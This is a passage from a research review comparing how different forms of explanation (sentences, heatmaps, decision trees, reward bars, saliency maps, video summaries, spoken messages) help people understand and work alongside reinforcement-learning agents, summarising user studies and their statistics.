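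| Value heatmap | 78.9% | 78.9% | 63.2% |
| Q-value sentences | 81.0% | 81.0% | 66.7% |
| No explanation | 75.0% | 70.0% | 55.0% |

People shown the influence sentences did significantly better than people given no explanation. They also did better than people shown the heatmap or the Q-values, but those differences were not statistically significant. Each group had only about 20 people. In the heatmap group, 12 of 19 people got both answers right, compared with 11 of 20 in the group given no explanation, so there is little sign that the heatmap helped.

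The influence sentence and the heatmap differed in content, which matters for this task. Participants needed to learn which shape was dangerous. They could read this in the influence sentence but had to work it out from the heatmap.

The results suggest that what an explanation contained mattered more than whether it was text or a picture, although the groups were too small to settle this. The Q-value sentences and the heatmap both presented the agent's values, and their results were almost the same. However, they differed in more than form, because the sentences gave only two averages while the heatmap gave a value for every place. The Q-value and influence sentences were both text, but the influence group did 19 percentage points better.

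Researchers could test this more directly by showing one group only the program's heatmap of penalties and another group the sentence about the dangerous shape.

#### Ratings and reasons

People rated how understandable each explanation was on a five-point scale, giving the influence sentences 4.38, the Q-value sentences 3.28 and the heatmap 3.00. They also found the influence sentences significantly more complete and satisfying than the heatmap, but did not trust them more.

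The researchers then examined how people explained their own predictions. In the influence group, 71% used the kind of information their explanation provided. Only 21% of the heatmap group and 28% of the Q-value group did so, and many in those groups relied on what they had seen the agent do before. One person described the heatmap as "confusing and unclear".

#### A test with only sentences

A second experiment used Crafter, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft, in which the agent gathers materials and makes tools to dig up a diamond. The researchers replaced the game's pictures with unrelated ones so people could not rely on their knowledge of Minecraft. They left out the heatmap because the agent passes through the same places several times during different tasks, so one value per place would not describe its plans.

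Of the three groups that made up the 96 participants, one read influence sentences, one read sentences with the agent's values, and one got no explanation. The influence sentences compared two options by listing what the agent would have to deal with next, such as building a table or avoiding zombies. Correct predictions rose from 41% before the explanation to 72% after it in the influence group, but stayed at 28% in the value group. In the group without an explanation, they fell from 38% to 34%.

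Since both explanations were text, this is clearer evidence that content matters. But the influence sentences nearly gave away some answers. In another task, participants had to order the factors that affected the agent, and the sentences already listed the main ones. Alabdulkarim and colleagues respond that many people combined the explanation with other information. Of the 96 answers they examined from the influence group, 41 relied on the explanation alone.

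Participants' ratings barely reflected the large gain in accuracy. The ratings differed significantly only on whether the explanation had sufficient detail, and the averages reported for that question appear to contradict the paper's account of which explanation did better. Some participants who answered well still wanted to know more about the agent's motives.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues state that they tested the content of explanations and did not try to compare styles of language. Their results therefore support telling people about sources of reward, but do not show that text is a better form of explanation than a heatmap.

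### One driving policy in four forms

The study that comes closest to changing presentation alone is about a simulated car on a three-lane highway. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, started from one complete policy and presented it in four ways:

- a decision tree
- text generated from the tree with a template
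- a modified text with simpler language and indentation
- a program made of "if" and "else" statements.

The tree is three levels deep, which gives eight possible outcomes. All four forms present the whole policy exactly, because the tree itself controls the car. A person had specified the policy for an earlier dataset, so the study shows how people read a policy rather than how well a method explains a trained network.

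Each of the 231 participants saw only one form of explanation. They watched a one-minute video of the car and then predicted its next moves in four short clips. They repeated the prediction task with the explanation in front of them, rated their confidence and answered questions about usability and trust.

People predicted the car's behavior best with the tree. An earlier version of the paper, *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023), estimates that, out of four questions, people answered 1.14 more correctly with the tree than with the template text, and 1.26 more than with the modified text. The statistical model behind these estimates adjusts for participants' backgrounds. Simplifying the text therefore did not appear to improve predictions.

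But people rated the modified text significantly more useful than the tree or the program. They also found the program harder to use than the other forms. No form had a significant effect on trust.

In this comparison, unlike the others, a difference in content can't explain the tree's advantage. The tree may have worked better because a reader can follow one branch and ignore the others, whereas a reader of the text has to find the relevant rule among several. Readers may still find sentences more familiar. The result doesn't extend to heatmaps, because a decision tree, unlike a heatmap, shows rules and contains words.

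### Preferences and individual differences

Terra and colleagues write that people prefer text to graphics whatever their expertise, but warn that text can make them rely on AI too much. They cite *ConvXAI* for the preference. In that study, Malandri, Mercorio and colleagues (2023) tested 45 people in three groups based on their jobs and use of technology, and all three groups preferred text.

That study covers explanations of black-box models in general, not reinforcement-learning agents. It also used a dialogue system that could clarify its explanations, so the preference may not apply to a fixed sentence. Mishra and colleagues found the opposite preference with long sentences about the taxi. The two studies suggest that people prefer some texts to some pictures, but they don't support a general rule.

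#### Advice in an unfamiliar city

Other researchers at Georgia Tech looked at whether people do best with the type of explanation they prefer. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), Silva, Schrum and colleagues had 30 people direct a self-driving car through a simulated city. At each junction, the car suggested a turn and explained it with a sentence, a decision tree or a feature-importance map, which is a kind of saliency map.

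About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and their explanations mentioned something irrelevant, such as the weather. Participants had learned to treat this as a warning. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, so the study tests how people use each form but not how well an algorithm can generate it.

People preferred the sentences to the other two forms and made fewer mistakes with them. The task may have favoured sentences. "Turn left because it's near noon" states the irrelevant reason outright, while a map that highlights objects in the street has no obvious way to show the time of day.

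Individual results differed from the averages. Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023), in *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study*, reported on 17 participants in what appears to be an early stage of the same research. More than a quarter performed best with a form other than sentences, and some participants did worst with the form they liked most.

In a second study, Silva and colleagues therefore tested a program that chose a form of explanation for each person by balancing their preferences against their performance. People made fewer mistakes with it than when the program chose at random or considered only their preferences. This is good evidence against letting people choose the form themselves, at least when they have to catch bad advice. But sentences were already the best form on average, so a stricter test is to compare the program with one that always shows sentences.

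#### Who benefits from which form

It is hard to predict which form will suit someone. In the highway study, the modified text did better relative to the tree and the program among people with less computer science experience. Whether people considered themselves visual or verbal learners made no significant difference.

Watching the car crash in the introductory video worsened people's attitude toward the explained agent but did not affect their predictions. People can therefore rate the same explanation lower because of what the agent does, even when they understand it just as well.

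Towers and colleagues found that age, gender, education and previous knowledge of AI or Ms. Pac-Man did not predict how accurately people identified goals. This is compatible with the effect of computer science experience in the highway study, because Towers and colleagues looked for people who did better overall, whereas the highway study also examined whether different people benefited from different forms of explanation.

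### Why the results clash

The main comparisons differ in several ways at once:

| | Forms | Same content? | Best performance | Highest ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towers and colleagues | Video, text with chart, sentence, saliency map | No | Video | Video |
| Mishra and colleagues | Flow diagrams, text | No | Not tested | Flow diagrams |
| Alabdulkarim and colleagues, grid | Influence sentences, heatmap, Q-value sentences | No | Influence sentences | Influence sentences, except for trust |
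| Tambwekar and Gombolay | Tree, two texts, program | Yes | Tree | Modified text for usefulness |
| Silva and colleagues | Sentences, maps, trees | No | Sentences | Sentences |

Length helps explain why text did so badly against PolicyExplainer and so well elsewhere. The students gave up on long lists of conditions, while the influence sentences and the driving advice were short. Length also affects pictures, but people can skip the branches of a diagram that don't apply.

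The information in the explanations, rather than their format, probably accounts for much of the difference on the grid and in Ms. Pac-Man. The explanation that did best on the grid identified the danger, and the one that did best in Ms. Pac-Man showed what the agent tended to do over time. The rankings might have changed if a heatmap had identified the danger on the grid and a text had described the same stretch of play in Ms. Pac-Man.

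The best form of explanation can change with the task, even when the forms look similar. Decision trees worked best for predicting what a car would do on the highway, but when people had to judge driving advice in the city, they preferred sentences and did better with them. A tree makes it easy to predict the car by matching its situation to a rule. To reject bad advice, a driver only has to notice one suspicious reason.

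The studies also use different measures, which don't always agree. In the highway study, people rated one form as more useful but predicted better with another. In the goal study, ratings did not correlate with accuracy. In the grid study, however, people who called their explanation useful were more likely to have predicted correctly. This may be because they saw the right answer after every prediction and could tell whether the explanation was helping. But feedback can't fully explain the difference, since drivers in the city study ran into roadblocks after a wrong turn and some still preferred a form that led them to make more mistakes.

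## Studies of combined presentations

A designer can show two forms of explanation together, which gives people more information about the agent but also more to read and reconcile. The main experiments on combinations use four groups so that researchers can measure what each form contributes.

### Reward bars

Several of these experiments use *reward bars*, a chart that splits an action's Q-value by type of reward. The designer sorts the rewards into types, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each type *c*. The parts add up to the ordinary reward and the ordinary Q-value:

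$$R(s,a) = \sum_{c} R_c(s,a) \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

The agent still picks the action with the highest total. For the taxi that is two squares above its passenger, the parts are:

| Action | Delivery | Ordinary steps | Illegal attempts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move south | 20 | −8 | 0 | 12 |
| Move north | 20 | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| Illegal pick-up | 20 | −8 | −10 | 2 |

A bar chart of these numbers shows that going north still ends in a delivery but takes two more steps. The chart also includes the rewards, which are missing from Khan and colleagues' sentences about the same choice.

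The types have to mean something to the reader, and the agent usually has to learn them separately from the start of its training.

### Saliency maps and reward bars in a strategy game

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested reward bars and saliency maps on 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course.

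The researchers built a small strategy game with a map divided into four quadrants. At each of 14 decision points, the agent must attack the object in one quadrant. It gains points when enemies take damage and loses points when it or its friends do. Its remaining health carries over to the next map.

All participants saw the game map, the agent's action and the score. One group also saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both, and a control group saw neither. The bars covered six types of reward, such as damaging an enemy fort. To make the saliency maps, a program changed one property of an object, such as its health or whether it was a friend, and measured how much a bar changed. Each bar had five saliency maps, so with six reward types and four possible targets, a single decision could have up to 120.

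Participants predicted the agent's target before they saw its action and the explanation, so they had to apply what they had learned from earlier decisions. At the end, they described how the agent makes its decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions to assess each person's mental model, giving 25% for each of four basic ideas and small bonuses or deductions for details.

| Comparison of mental-model scores | p-value | Share of the variation explained |
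|---|---|---|
| Both forms against neither | 0.005 | 12% |
| Everyone with reward bars against everyone without | 0.012 | 5% |
| Everyone with saliency maps against everyone without | 0.086 | 2% |

The last column follows from the test statistics in the paper. Only the group with both forms scored significantly better than the control group. The paper reports no direct test of both forms against reward bars alone, so this result doesn't show that the combination is better. The other two comparisons also include the people who saw both forms, which raises the averages in those comparisons. The results are compatible with the bars helping somewhat, the maps helping a little, and the benefits adding up.

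#### What each form helped people notice

The written descriptions show more clearly what people took from each form:

| Idea in the description | People who mentioned it | Of these, people who saw the form |
|---|---|---|
| The agent maximizes its score | 46 | 36 saw reward bars |
| It considers its future score | 13 | 9 saw reward bars |
| It expects penalties that it has no reason to fear | 8 | 8 saw reward bars |
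| It changes its behaviour when it is about to die | 15 | 10 saw saliency maps |

About half of the participants saw each form, so if a form made no difference, it would account for about half of each row. For the future score and behaviour near death, chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to the form about one time in seven. The other two rows are much stronger evidence for the bars.

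The agent's unwarranted expectation of penalties was a flaw that arose in training, unlike the hint pixels that Greydanus and colleagues had planted in Breakout. While learning, the agent sometimes acted at random and hit its friends, and its training method, SARSA, includes the effects of such random actions in the Q-values. The agent therefore predicted heavy penalties for harming friends even when it attacked an enemy, although once trained it seemed to attack friends only when it had no alternative.

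The reward bars showed this as a large negative bar beside a harmless action, but only 8 of the about 62 people who saw the bars mentioned it.

#### Predictions and overload

The benefit didn't consistently extend to predictions. No group improved over the 14 decisions, and the most helpful explanation varied by decision.

At four decision points, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly, so explanations had little room to improve predictions. At two others, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of its kind, and no group beat the 25% expected from guessing. At one of these two, everyone who had seen only reward bars was wrong. The agent's own health was decisive there, and Anderson and colleagues suggest that people needed the saliency maps to realize this. At another decision point, the agent left a friend in danger and attacked an enemy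 elsewhere. Of the 19 people who predicted this, 13 had seen reward bars.

At decision points 6, 9 and 11, the group that saw both forms of explanation made the worst predictions and the control group made the best. At point 6, the agent attacked the enemy with the least health, and one control participant guessed this target for that reason. A participant who saw both forms considered the agent's own health, then who was a friend, then which enemies had more health, and chose the wrong target.

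At every decision point, people who saw both forms also took longer than the control group's time plus the extra time each form added on its own. They ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times in the other three groups combined. With about 31 people per group, that is roughly 4% of their decisions, compared with less than 1% in the other groups.

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) is a longer account of the experiment and adds results from the NASA Task Load Index. This questionnaire asks about mental, physical and time demands, effort, success and frustration. The combined explanation imposed "disproportionately high cognitive loads".

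Some of that load may have been worthwhile, since learning from an explanation takes effort. *Extraneous* load is effort that doesn't help with the problem, such as searching for the relevant part of a display. The questionnaire's six scales don't separate worthwhile load from extraneous load, but the poor predictions at three decision points suggest that at least some of the effort was extraneous. A single map beside a single set of bars might have been much easier to use.

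### Choosing which moments to show

Anderson and colleagues could show every decision because their game had only 14. Most agents make thousands, so someone has to choose which ones people will see. HIGHLIGHTS is an algorithm that does this for strategy summaries. It runs the agent many times, scores the importance of each state, and keeps the states with the highest scores, along with a few moments before and after each one. The original score is the gap between the best and worst actions:

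$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also avoids clips that look alike.

The formula doesn't suit every game. In the taxi game, it would give every state the same importance, because the worst action is always an illegal pick-up or drop-off. That action loses 10 points and changes nothing else, so the gap between the best and worst actions is always 10.

In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues had a related problem with their Ms. Pac-Man agents, which neglected some of the nine joystick actions. The Q-values of neglected actions can be arbitrarily low, so the researchers scored each state by the gap between its best and second-best actions. However, if the two best actions are equally good, the state scores zero even when every other action would be disastrous.

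#### Adding saliency maps to the clips

A 2021 study by Huber and colleagues tested whether saliency maps make strategy summaries more informative, using 133 online participants and three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One agent learned from the normal game score, one earned rewards only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty of 100 whenever a ghost caught it.

Each summary contained five clips. Two groups watched clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and two watched clips chosen at random. One group in each pair also saw a green saliency map laid over the game. Participants selected up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent, described its strategy, and chose which of two agents should play on their behalf. This choice tested whether participants trusted the agent that scored better.

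| | Random clips | Random clips with maps | Selected clips | Selected clips with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for naming important objects | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Better agent chosen | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |

Selecting the clips well significantly improved the object scores both with and without maps (p < 0.001 and p = 0.008). It also helped people choose the better agent, but that gain was significant only without maps (p = 0.014). When analysing the agents' strategies, people were more satisfied with the selected clips.

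The maps brought no significant benefit on any task, though two results came close. With random clips, the share of correct choices between agents was 65% with maps and 54% without (p = 0.062). With selected clips, written descriptions scored an average of 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without (p = 0.088). Most of the difference in description scores came from remarks that an agent concentrates on the area around Pac-Man. The marking scheme gave a point for this observation, which participants could read directly from the maps.

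The maps may even have been harmful with random clips, where the object score fell by half. The researchers tested only for an improvement and reported a p-value of 0.965. A test for a decline would have given about 0.035.

Huber and colleagues suggest several reasons why the maps helped little. A map that changes during a video is hard to follow, and most participants didn't mention the maps when they justified their answers. One participant was unsure whether to prefer an agent that "looked" around the board or one that focused on a small area. In pilot studies, some people took widely spread attention as a sign of a good agent, although the agent had not yet learned what was important.

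The saliency maps were also poorly suited to these three agents, which all relied mainly on the area around Pac-Man. Even a correct map could therefore reveal little about how their goals differed. A video clip, by contrast, could show an agent rushing to a power pill and then ignoring the ghosts it could now eat. In the later goal-identification study, people also learned much more from video than from saliency maps.

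Among the nineteen participants who had taken an AI course or done AI research, those who saw heatmaps were better at choosing between agents than those who did not. Each group had only four or five of these participants, so the result is only a reason for another study.

*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) compares ways of using side-by-side videos to show an agent's behaviour before and after feedback. Clips selected for a striking contrast helped people evaluate the change more accurately and counteracted their assumption that feedback always makes an agent better.

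### Reward bars with selected scenes

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) used reward bars instead of saliency maps in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They expected bars to be easier to interpret because a bar shows the agent's expected reward, whereas people must infer from a saliency map how a highlighted object affects the decision.

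After screening, one study had 127 participants, who judged four agents that drove on a simulated highway, and the other had 159, who judged three Ms. Pac-Man agents. The agents differed in how much they valued each type of reward. For example, the highway agent "Fast and Furious" earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-hand lane. Participants compared two types of reward at a time and said which one the agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent.

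Half of the groups saw moments selected by HIGHLIGHTS, and half saw random ones. Within each half, one group also got reward bars. The groups without bars watched short videos. The groups with bars saw a still image of each moment instead, because bars take time to read and differ from state to state.

Most of the improvement came from the bars. In both studies, each group with bars did significantly better than each group without them. Showing selected rather than random moments made a significant difference only in Ms. Pac-Man, and only for people who had no bars.

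Septon and colleagues point to difficult cases in which the combination seemed to help. When people had to work out that "Fast and Furious" preferred speeding up to changing lanes, 55% were right with selected moments and bars, 44% with random moments and bars, 26% with selected videos and 18% with random videos. But the first two figures are uncertain (41–69% and 34–54%), so the advantage of the combination could easily be due to chance.

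The evidence from the other case is even weaker. One Ms. Pac-Man agent slightly preferred eating blue ghosts to eating normal pills. About 30% of people who saw selected moments recognized this preference, whether or not they also saw bars, compared with 20% and 12% in the two groups that saw random moments. The question had three possible answers, so guessing would have been right about 33% of the time.

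#### How far the task favoured the bars

The bars show how much of each reward an agent expects, and participants had to judge which reward it values most. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited this task too well. The match was especially close in Ms. Pac-Man, where the researchers determined the correct answers from the agents' actions and Q-values, because the bars display those Q-values. The highway study gives more reliable evidence because its correct answers came from the reward settings, but the bars' advantage there was less clear-cut (p-values of 0.014 to 0.018, compared with less than 0.001 in Ms. Pac-Man).

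A long bar doesn't always mean a strong preference. For example, a Ms. Pac-Man agent can expect many points from normal pills because the maze is full of them.

The change from video to still images complicates the comparison further. People can study a still image at their own pace, which may have helped the groups with bars. But they also could not see what the agent did before and after each moment. A group that saw the still images without bars would have shown how much the change of format mattered.

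Satisfaction ratings hardly reflected these results. On the highway, ratings did not differ between groups. In Ms. Pac-Man, random videos were rated 4.93 out of 7 and the other three explanations between 5.34 and 5.39, even though people shown bars answered far more accurately than people shown selected videos.

### Video with gameplay data

HIGHLIGHTS-VIS builds on the same method of finding important moments, but presents data about the agent's play. Pierson, Arendt and colleagues (2024) compared it with video summaries in *Comparing explanations in RL*. Pierson's master's thesis, *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*, appears to describe the same study. Pierson adapted HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to collect a broad range of data on how agents interacted with Ms. Pac-Man and built explanations from these data.

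In the study, 232 people saw a video summary, the data-based explanation or both. Each person answered questions about two agents' next moves, the regions important to them, the risks they faced and their overall ability. Pierson reports that the data-based explanations led to more correct answers, but adds that the most helpful explanation can depend on the context. The main conclusions don't include a claim that the combination was better than either explanation alone. How much people said they trusted an assessment did not directly match how well they performed.

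Video did best in the goal-identification study, but two of the three alternatives covered only the next action, whereas Pierson's data described an agent's play more broadly.

In one task, *From Actions to Words* (2025) compared text and video as alternatives. Participants got either a summary written by a language model or a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video, then had to pick which of three short videos showed the same agent. The text group had to match a description to a video, while the video group could match one video to another. Each participant got only one kind of summary in this task, so the results can't show whether adding a written summary to the video would help people understand it.

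### A language model that chooses the explanation

One way to avoid overload is to show only the explanation that answers the user's question. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a system in which a language model chooses the explanation. The user asks about an agent in ordinary language and gets a chart and a short text about the chart.

The demonstration uses an agent that controls two pumps feeding four connected water tanks. It has to keep the two lower tanks at levels set by an operator. Five copies of a language model, each with its own instructions, divide the work:

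- The *coordinator* matches the question to an explanation method.
- The *coder* writes any program the method needs.
- The *evaluator* checks that the program does what the user asked.
- The *debugger* suggests corrections when it doesn't.
- The *explainer* describes the resulting charts in words.

The system can use SHAP scores to show which inputs most affected an action. It can also run a simulation forward to split the expected reward by type and by time, much like reward bars. This requires an accurate simulation but no retraining of the agent.

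Questions of the form "What if?" can concern a single action, a completely different control rule or a general style of behaviour. If someone asks for more conservative control, the program moves each action only part of the way from its previous value towards the agent's choice:

$$a_t^{\text{new}} = a_{t-1}^{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(a_t^{\text{agent}} - a_{t-1}^{\text{new}})$$

With α = 0.3, a pump at 2 volts goes to 3.2 volts when the agent chooses 6. The system then simulates the result and compares it with what the agent would have achieved.

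Kim and colleagues first used 90 questions they had generated to test whether the coordinator picks the right method. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked correctly 97.5% of the time when the instructions included examples and 96.6% of the time when they didn't. The smallest model tested, GPT-4.1-nano, was right 88.7% of the time with examples and 85.0% without. Newer models are much stronger, so choosing a method is unlikely to be the main difficulty for such a system today.

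The researchers also asked for ten different control rules and repeated the test seven times. The system needed fewer attempts and failed less often with the debugger. The coder often repeated the same mistake without it.

The researchers assessed the explanations by reading the charts and texts for three types of question, and judged them accurate and intuitive. In one example, the text correctly explained that doing the opposite of what the agent chose would steady one tank but disturb the other. They ran no user study, so the evaluation can't show whether combining chart and text helps an operator, or whether the chart alone would be enough.

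The evaluator checks the generated programs but not the explainer's sentences, so it doesn't guard against the explainer misreading a chart. An operator who relies on the text because the chart is hard to understand may not notice the error either. The instructions to the explainer do limit the text's length, because too much information may distract users.

### Pairing a sentence with a heatmap

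None of these experiments combines a template sentence with a heatmap. The closest cases are TalkToAgent's texts about charts and the causal sentences that Madumal and colleagues showed with a small graph. Huber and colleagues planned to add written explanations to help people interpret saliency maps. To avoid overload, they proposed showing the strategy summary first and the maps only on request.

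Adding a sentence to a heatmap could clarify whether the agent is chasing a highlighted ghost or avoiding it. But the sentence might also make the heatmap redundant, and comparing people who see both with people who see neither would not show whether it does.

The influence predictors of Alabdulkarim and colleagues would suit a proper test of combined presentations. One group would see the penalty map, another would read the sentence about the dangerous shape, and a third would get both. Researchers could then compare the third group with the sentence-only group on accuracy and time.

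## Explanations given while people work with the agent

In most of the user studies described so far, people watched an agent and then answered questions, so they had time to study an explanation. People working with an agent have to read or listen to explanations while doing a job, and a message about the agent's next move is useless once the agent has moved. Researchers judge the outcome by the team's score or completion time, and an explanation can make these worse even if it teaches people something true about the agent.

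Several of these studies use Overcooked-AI, a simplified cooking game in which a person and an agent each control a cook in a small kitchen. They put ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and serve the soup, typically for 20 points. The cooks share the score but can't stand on the same square, so they often get in each other's way.

### Messages from a two-level agent

Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, added template messages to an Overcooked agent that makes decisions at two levels. The upper level, the Manager, picks one of twelve subtasks, such as "pick up onion from dispenser" or "serve soup". The lower level, the Worker, picks the individual moves that carry it out. Both levels learned by reinforcement learning.

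The program inserts the Manager's chosen subtask directly into a template, so it doesn't have to work out conditions from a log. Each message matches the Manager's choice when it is written. But the Manager doesn't plan ahead and chooses again at every time step, ten times a second, so a message such as "I'm going to get an onion" can be out of date a tenth of a second later.

In a pilot with eight graduate students, the program displayed a message at every step. The students had trouble understanding the messages, let alone reacting to them, and said they concentrated on the game instead. The Manager often switched subtasks briefly even when the agent was working steadily, and the messages presented these switches as new intentions.

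Fernandes and Sardinha therefore limited the messages to four situations, in order of priority:

| Trigger | When it applies | Example of a template |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | The person is on the agent's target square or close to its path | "Excuse me, I want to [subtask]." |
| Critical path | The subtask is essential for progress, such as adding the last onion | "I'll [subtask]" |
| Distance | The agent has walked a set number of squares since the last message | "I'm going to [subtask]" |
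| Subtask change | The Manager has switched to a new subtask | "Now I'll [subtask]." |

The program waits at least six seconds between messages, so an 80-second game can contain at most 14 messages, although the Manager makes 800 choices. The wait also means that if the agent drops a subtask just after announcing it, the program can't correct the announcement for up to 60 steps.

### Text against speech

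The main experiment had 38 participants. One group got no explanations, a second saw each message for four seconds in a bar at the bottom of the screen, and a third heard the messages in a computer voice. Everyone played four 80-second games in the same kitchen, where the cooks have to walk around a central counter.

Text and speech used the same triggers and the same words. The comparison therefore isolates presentation, which few studies in this field do.

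| | No explanation (14 people) | Text (14 people) | Speech (10 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 125.00 | 112.86 | 116.00 |
| Improvement per game | 4.57 | 8.00 | 11.20 |
| Bond with the agent (1 to 7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

Explanations had no significant effect on performance. The two groups that got them averaged 114.17 points, about half a soup's worth of points below the control group (p = .136). The text and speech groups also had similar scores (p = .745), but the sample was too small to show that the two formats work equally well. The results are compatible with a true difference from about 17 points in favour of text to 23 in favour of speech.

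Scores improved faster with explanations, though not significantly (p = .087), which Fernandes and Sardinha see as a possible benefit. The same figures could also mean that the groups with explanations started lower and at best caught up. Combining each group's average with its rate of improvement gives estimated scores for the first game of 118 without explanations, 101 with text and 99 with speech, and for the last game of 132, 125 and 133. Perhaps the messages distracted players at first, or the groups with explanations happened to include weaker players.

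The rates are also sensitive to small changes in the sample. In a shorter conference version of the study, Fernandes and Sardinha report that the control group improved by 5.39 points per game, and their test statistics imply one fewer participant. Leaving out that one person seems to have narrowed the gap.

#### Messages that people missed

Several people in the text group didn't notice the messages until later games. One had been watching the middle of the screen and realized only in the last game that the agent was communicating. People in the speech group didn't have this problem, so the two groups took in different amounts of the same content. Putting the text in a better place, such as next to the agent, might change the result.

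Speech didn't seem more tiring than text. Ratings of mental demand were almost identical, at 3.1 out of 7 for text and 3.2 for speech, and no other measure of workload differed significantly.

#### The cost of speaking

Spoken explanations lowered people's reported bond with the agent, measured by part of a questionnaire on how well a person and a machine work together. The three groups differed significantly even after correcting for testing 13 scales (p = .003). The speech group gave lower ratings than both the text group and the group with no explanation, which did not differ significantly from each other.

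Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that people treat a spoken announcement as a commitment, which this Manager can't keep. A participant in the text group noticed that, in the last two games, the agent repeatedly announced one thing and then did another. Such contradictions are much easier to notice when spoken aloud than when shown in a bar at the edge of the screen. The suggestion is plausible, and researchers could test it by comparing this Manager with one that has to finish every subtask it announces.

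The voice came from each participant's own browser, so its quality varied, and Fernandes and Sardinha acknowledge that an unnatural voice alone could lower the ratings. The conference version reports no significant effect on any of these ratings. The two versions evidently analyse the questionnaires differently, so the finding needs replication.

Some participants wanted a different kind of message. One wanted to divide the work with the agent and tell it to act differently. Another would have preferred "Get out the way" to "I'm trying to serve a plate", because it would tell the person what to do. The agent has no model of its partner's intentions, so better wording alone could not meet these requests.

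### Status phrases and decision trees in Minecraft

The participants in that experiment were mostly experienced gamers, which may matter. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) found that the same explanations helped some players and slowed others. In their version of the building game Minecraft, a person and an agent work together to make a house from 89 pieces. The agent gathers materials and makes tools, but only the person can build.

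The agent follows two small decision trees that the researchers wrote by hand instead of training. It uses one to infer what the person is doing and the other to choose its own action based on that inference. A *status* display shows only the results, such as "Human is Building" and "Chop Birch Wood". A *tree* display shows both complete trees with the current branch highlighted, so it differs from the status display in format and also shows the reasons for an action.

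In a first experiment, 48 people watched the game without playing it. Every two minutes, the researchers hid the screen and asked them questions. Both displays helped people understand how the agent makes decisions, but only the trees helped them predict its behaviour.

In a second experiment, 30 other people played with the agent. Each built the house three times, once without explanations, once with status phrases and once with trees. The researchers divided them into 13 novices and 17 experts according to how fast they had built the house alone. Novices finished significantly faster with status phrases than with trees or no explanation, and the trees gave them no benefit. Experts took significantly longer with explanations than without. They were also slower when the display included the agent's inferences about them as well as its policy.

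People learned the most with the trees when they had no other task, but the trees didn't help anyone build a house faster. Paleja and colleagues attribute this to the attention the displays require. Experts may also have had less to learn, since they could already guess what a helpful teammate would do. The novice and expert groups are small, and the researchers formed them after seeing two clusters in the building times. Even the novices had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours.

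#### Reading the tree between games

Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, tested whether people benefit from studying an agent's decision tree during a break. The study used Overcooked-AI and had 50 participants in five groups. They trained agents whose policies were decision trees with only two or three possible outcomes. People who saw the tree between games did no better than people who played with the same agent and never saw it, which suggests that attention is not the only problem.

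A third group could also edit the tree. In one of the two kitchens, these people scored significantly higher than those who could only look at the tree, and they improved over their four games. Knowing how an agent decides may be of little use to people who can't change it, although a small benefit from seeing the tree would be hard to detect with ten people per group.

Having a better partner also mattered more than having an explanation. In the other kitchen, people scored significantly higher with a neural-network agent, which they could not inspect or edit, than with any of the tree agents.

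### Drawing the agent's next moves

Other researchers have had more success with pictures of what the agent is about to do. For *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024), Wang, Chen and colleagues trained a separate network to predict an Overcooked agent's next three actions from the last ten steps of the game. Their program draws the predictions as arrows and icons on the squares where the agent will probably be. It works with any agent whose games the researchers can record, but it doesn't show the reasons for a move.

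The 87 participants each played ten games, with two agents in five kitchens. One group saw the network's predictions, one saw random predictions drawn in the same way, and one saw none. The network's predictions significantly raised scores in four of the five kitchens. In the fifth, the two cooks could divide the work so that their paths hardly crossed, which left little for a prediction to improve.

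Random predictions brought no significant improvement, so the arrows themselves were not what helped. Unlike the comparison between text and speech, this design keeps the presentation the same and changes the content. The network's predictions were useful despite being imperfect. With human partners, it predicted between 60% and 87% of the actions correctly, depending on the kitchen and the agent.

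The evidence is somewhat weaker than the reported p-values indicate, because the overall tests treat games as independent even though each person played several. The game ran at five steps a second, half the speed of Fernandes and Sardinha's game, so people had more time to react.

The arrows may have worked better than the subtask messages because they appeared where people were already looking and showed exactly which squares to avoid. They also changed as the game went on, while a message could be several seconds old. But the studies differ in content, timing and presentation. Testing an icon of the agent's current subtask above its head would help to show which of these differences mattered.

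#### When a drawn plan gets in the way

In *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2022), Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey tested six displays on 180 people in a fast game where players defend cities from missiles. One display drew lines between the missiles in the order the agent would aim at them. When people did the aiming themselves, the share of threatening missiles they hit was 9 percentage points lower with these lines than without any help, and 4 points higher with numbers showing which missiles to target first.

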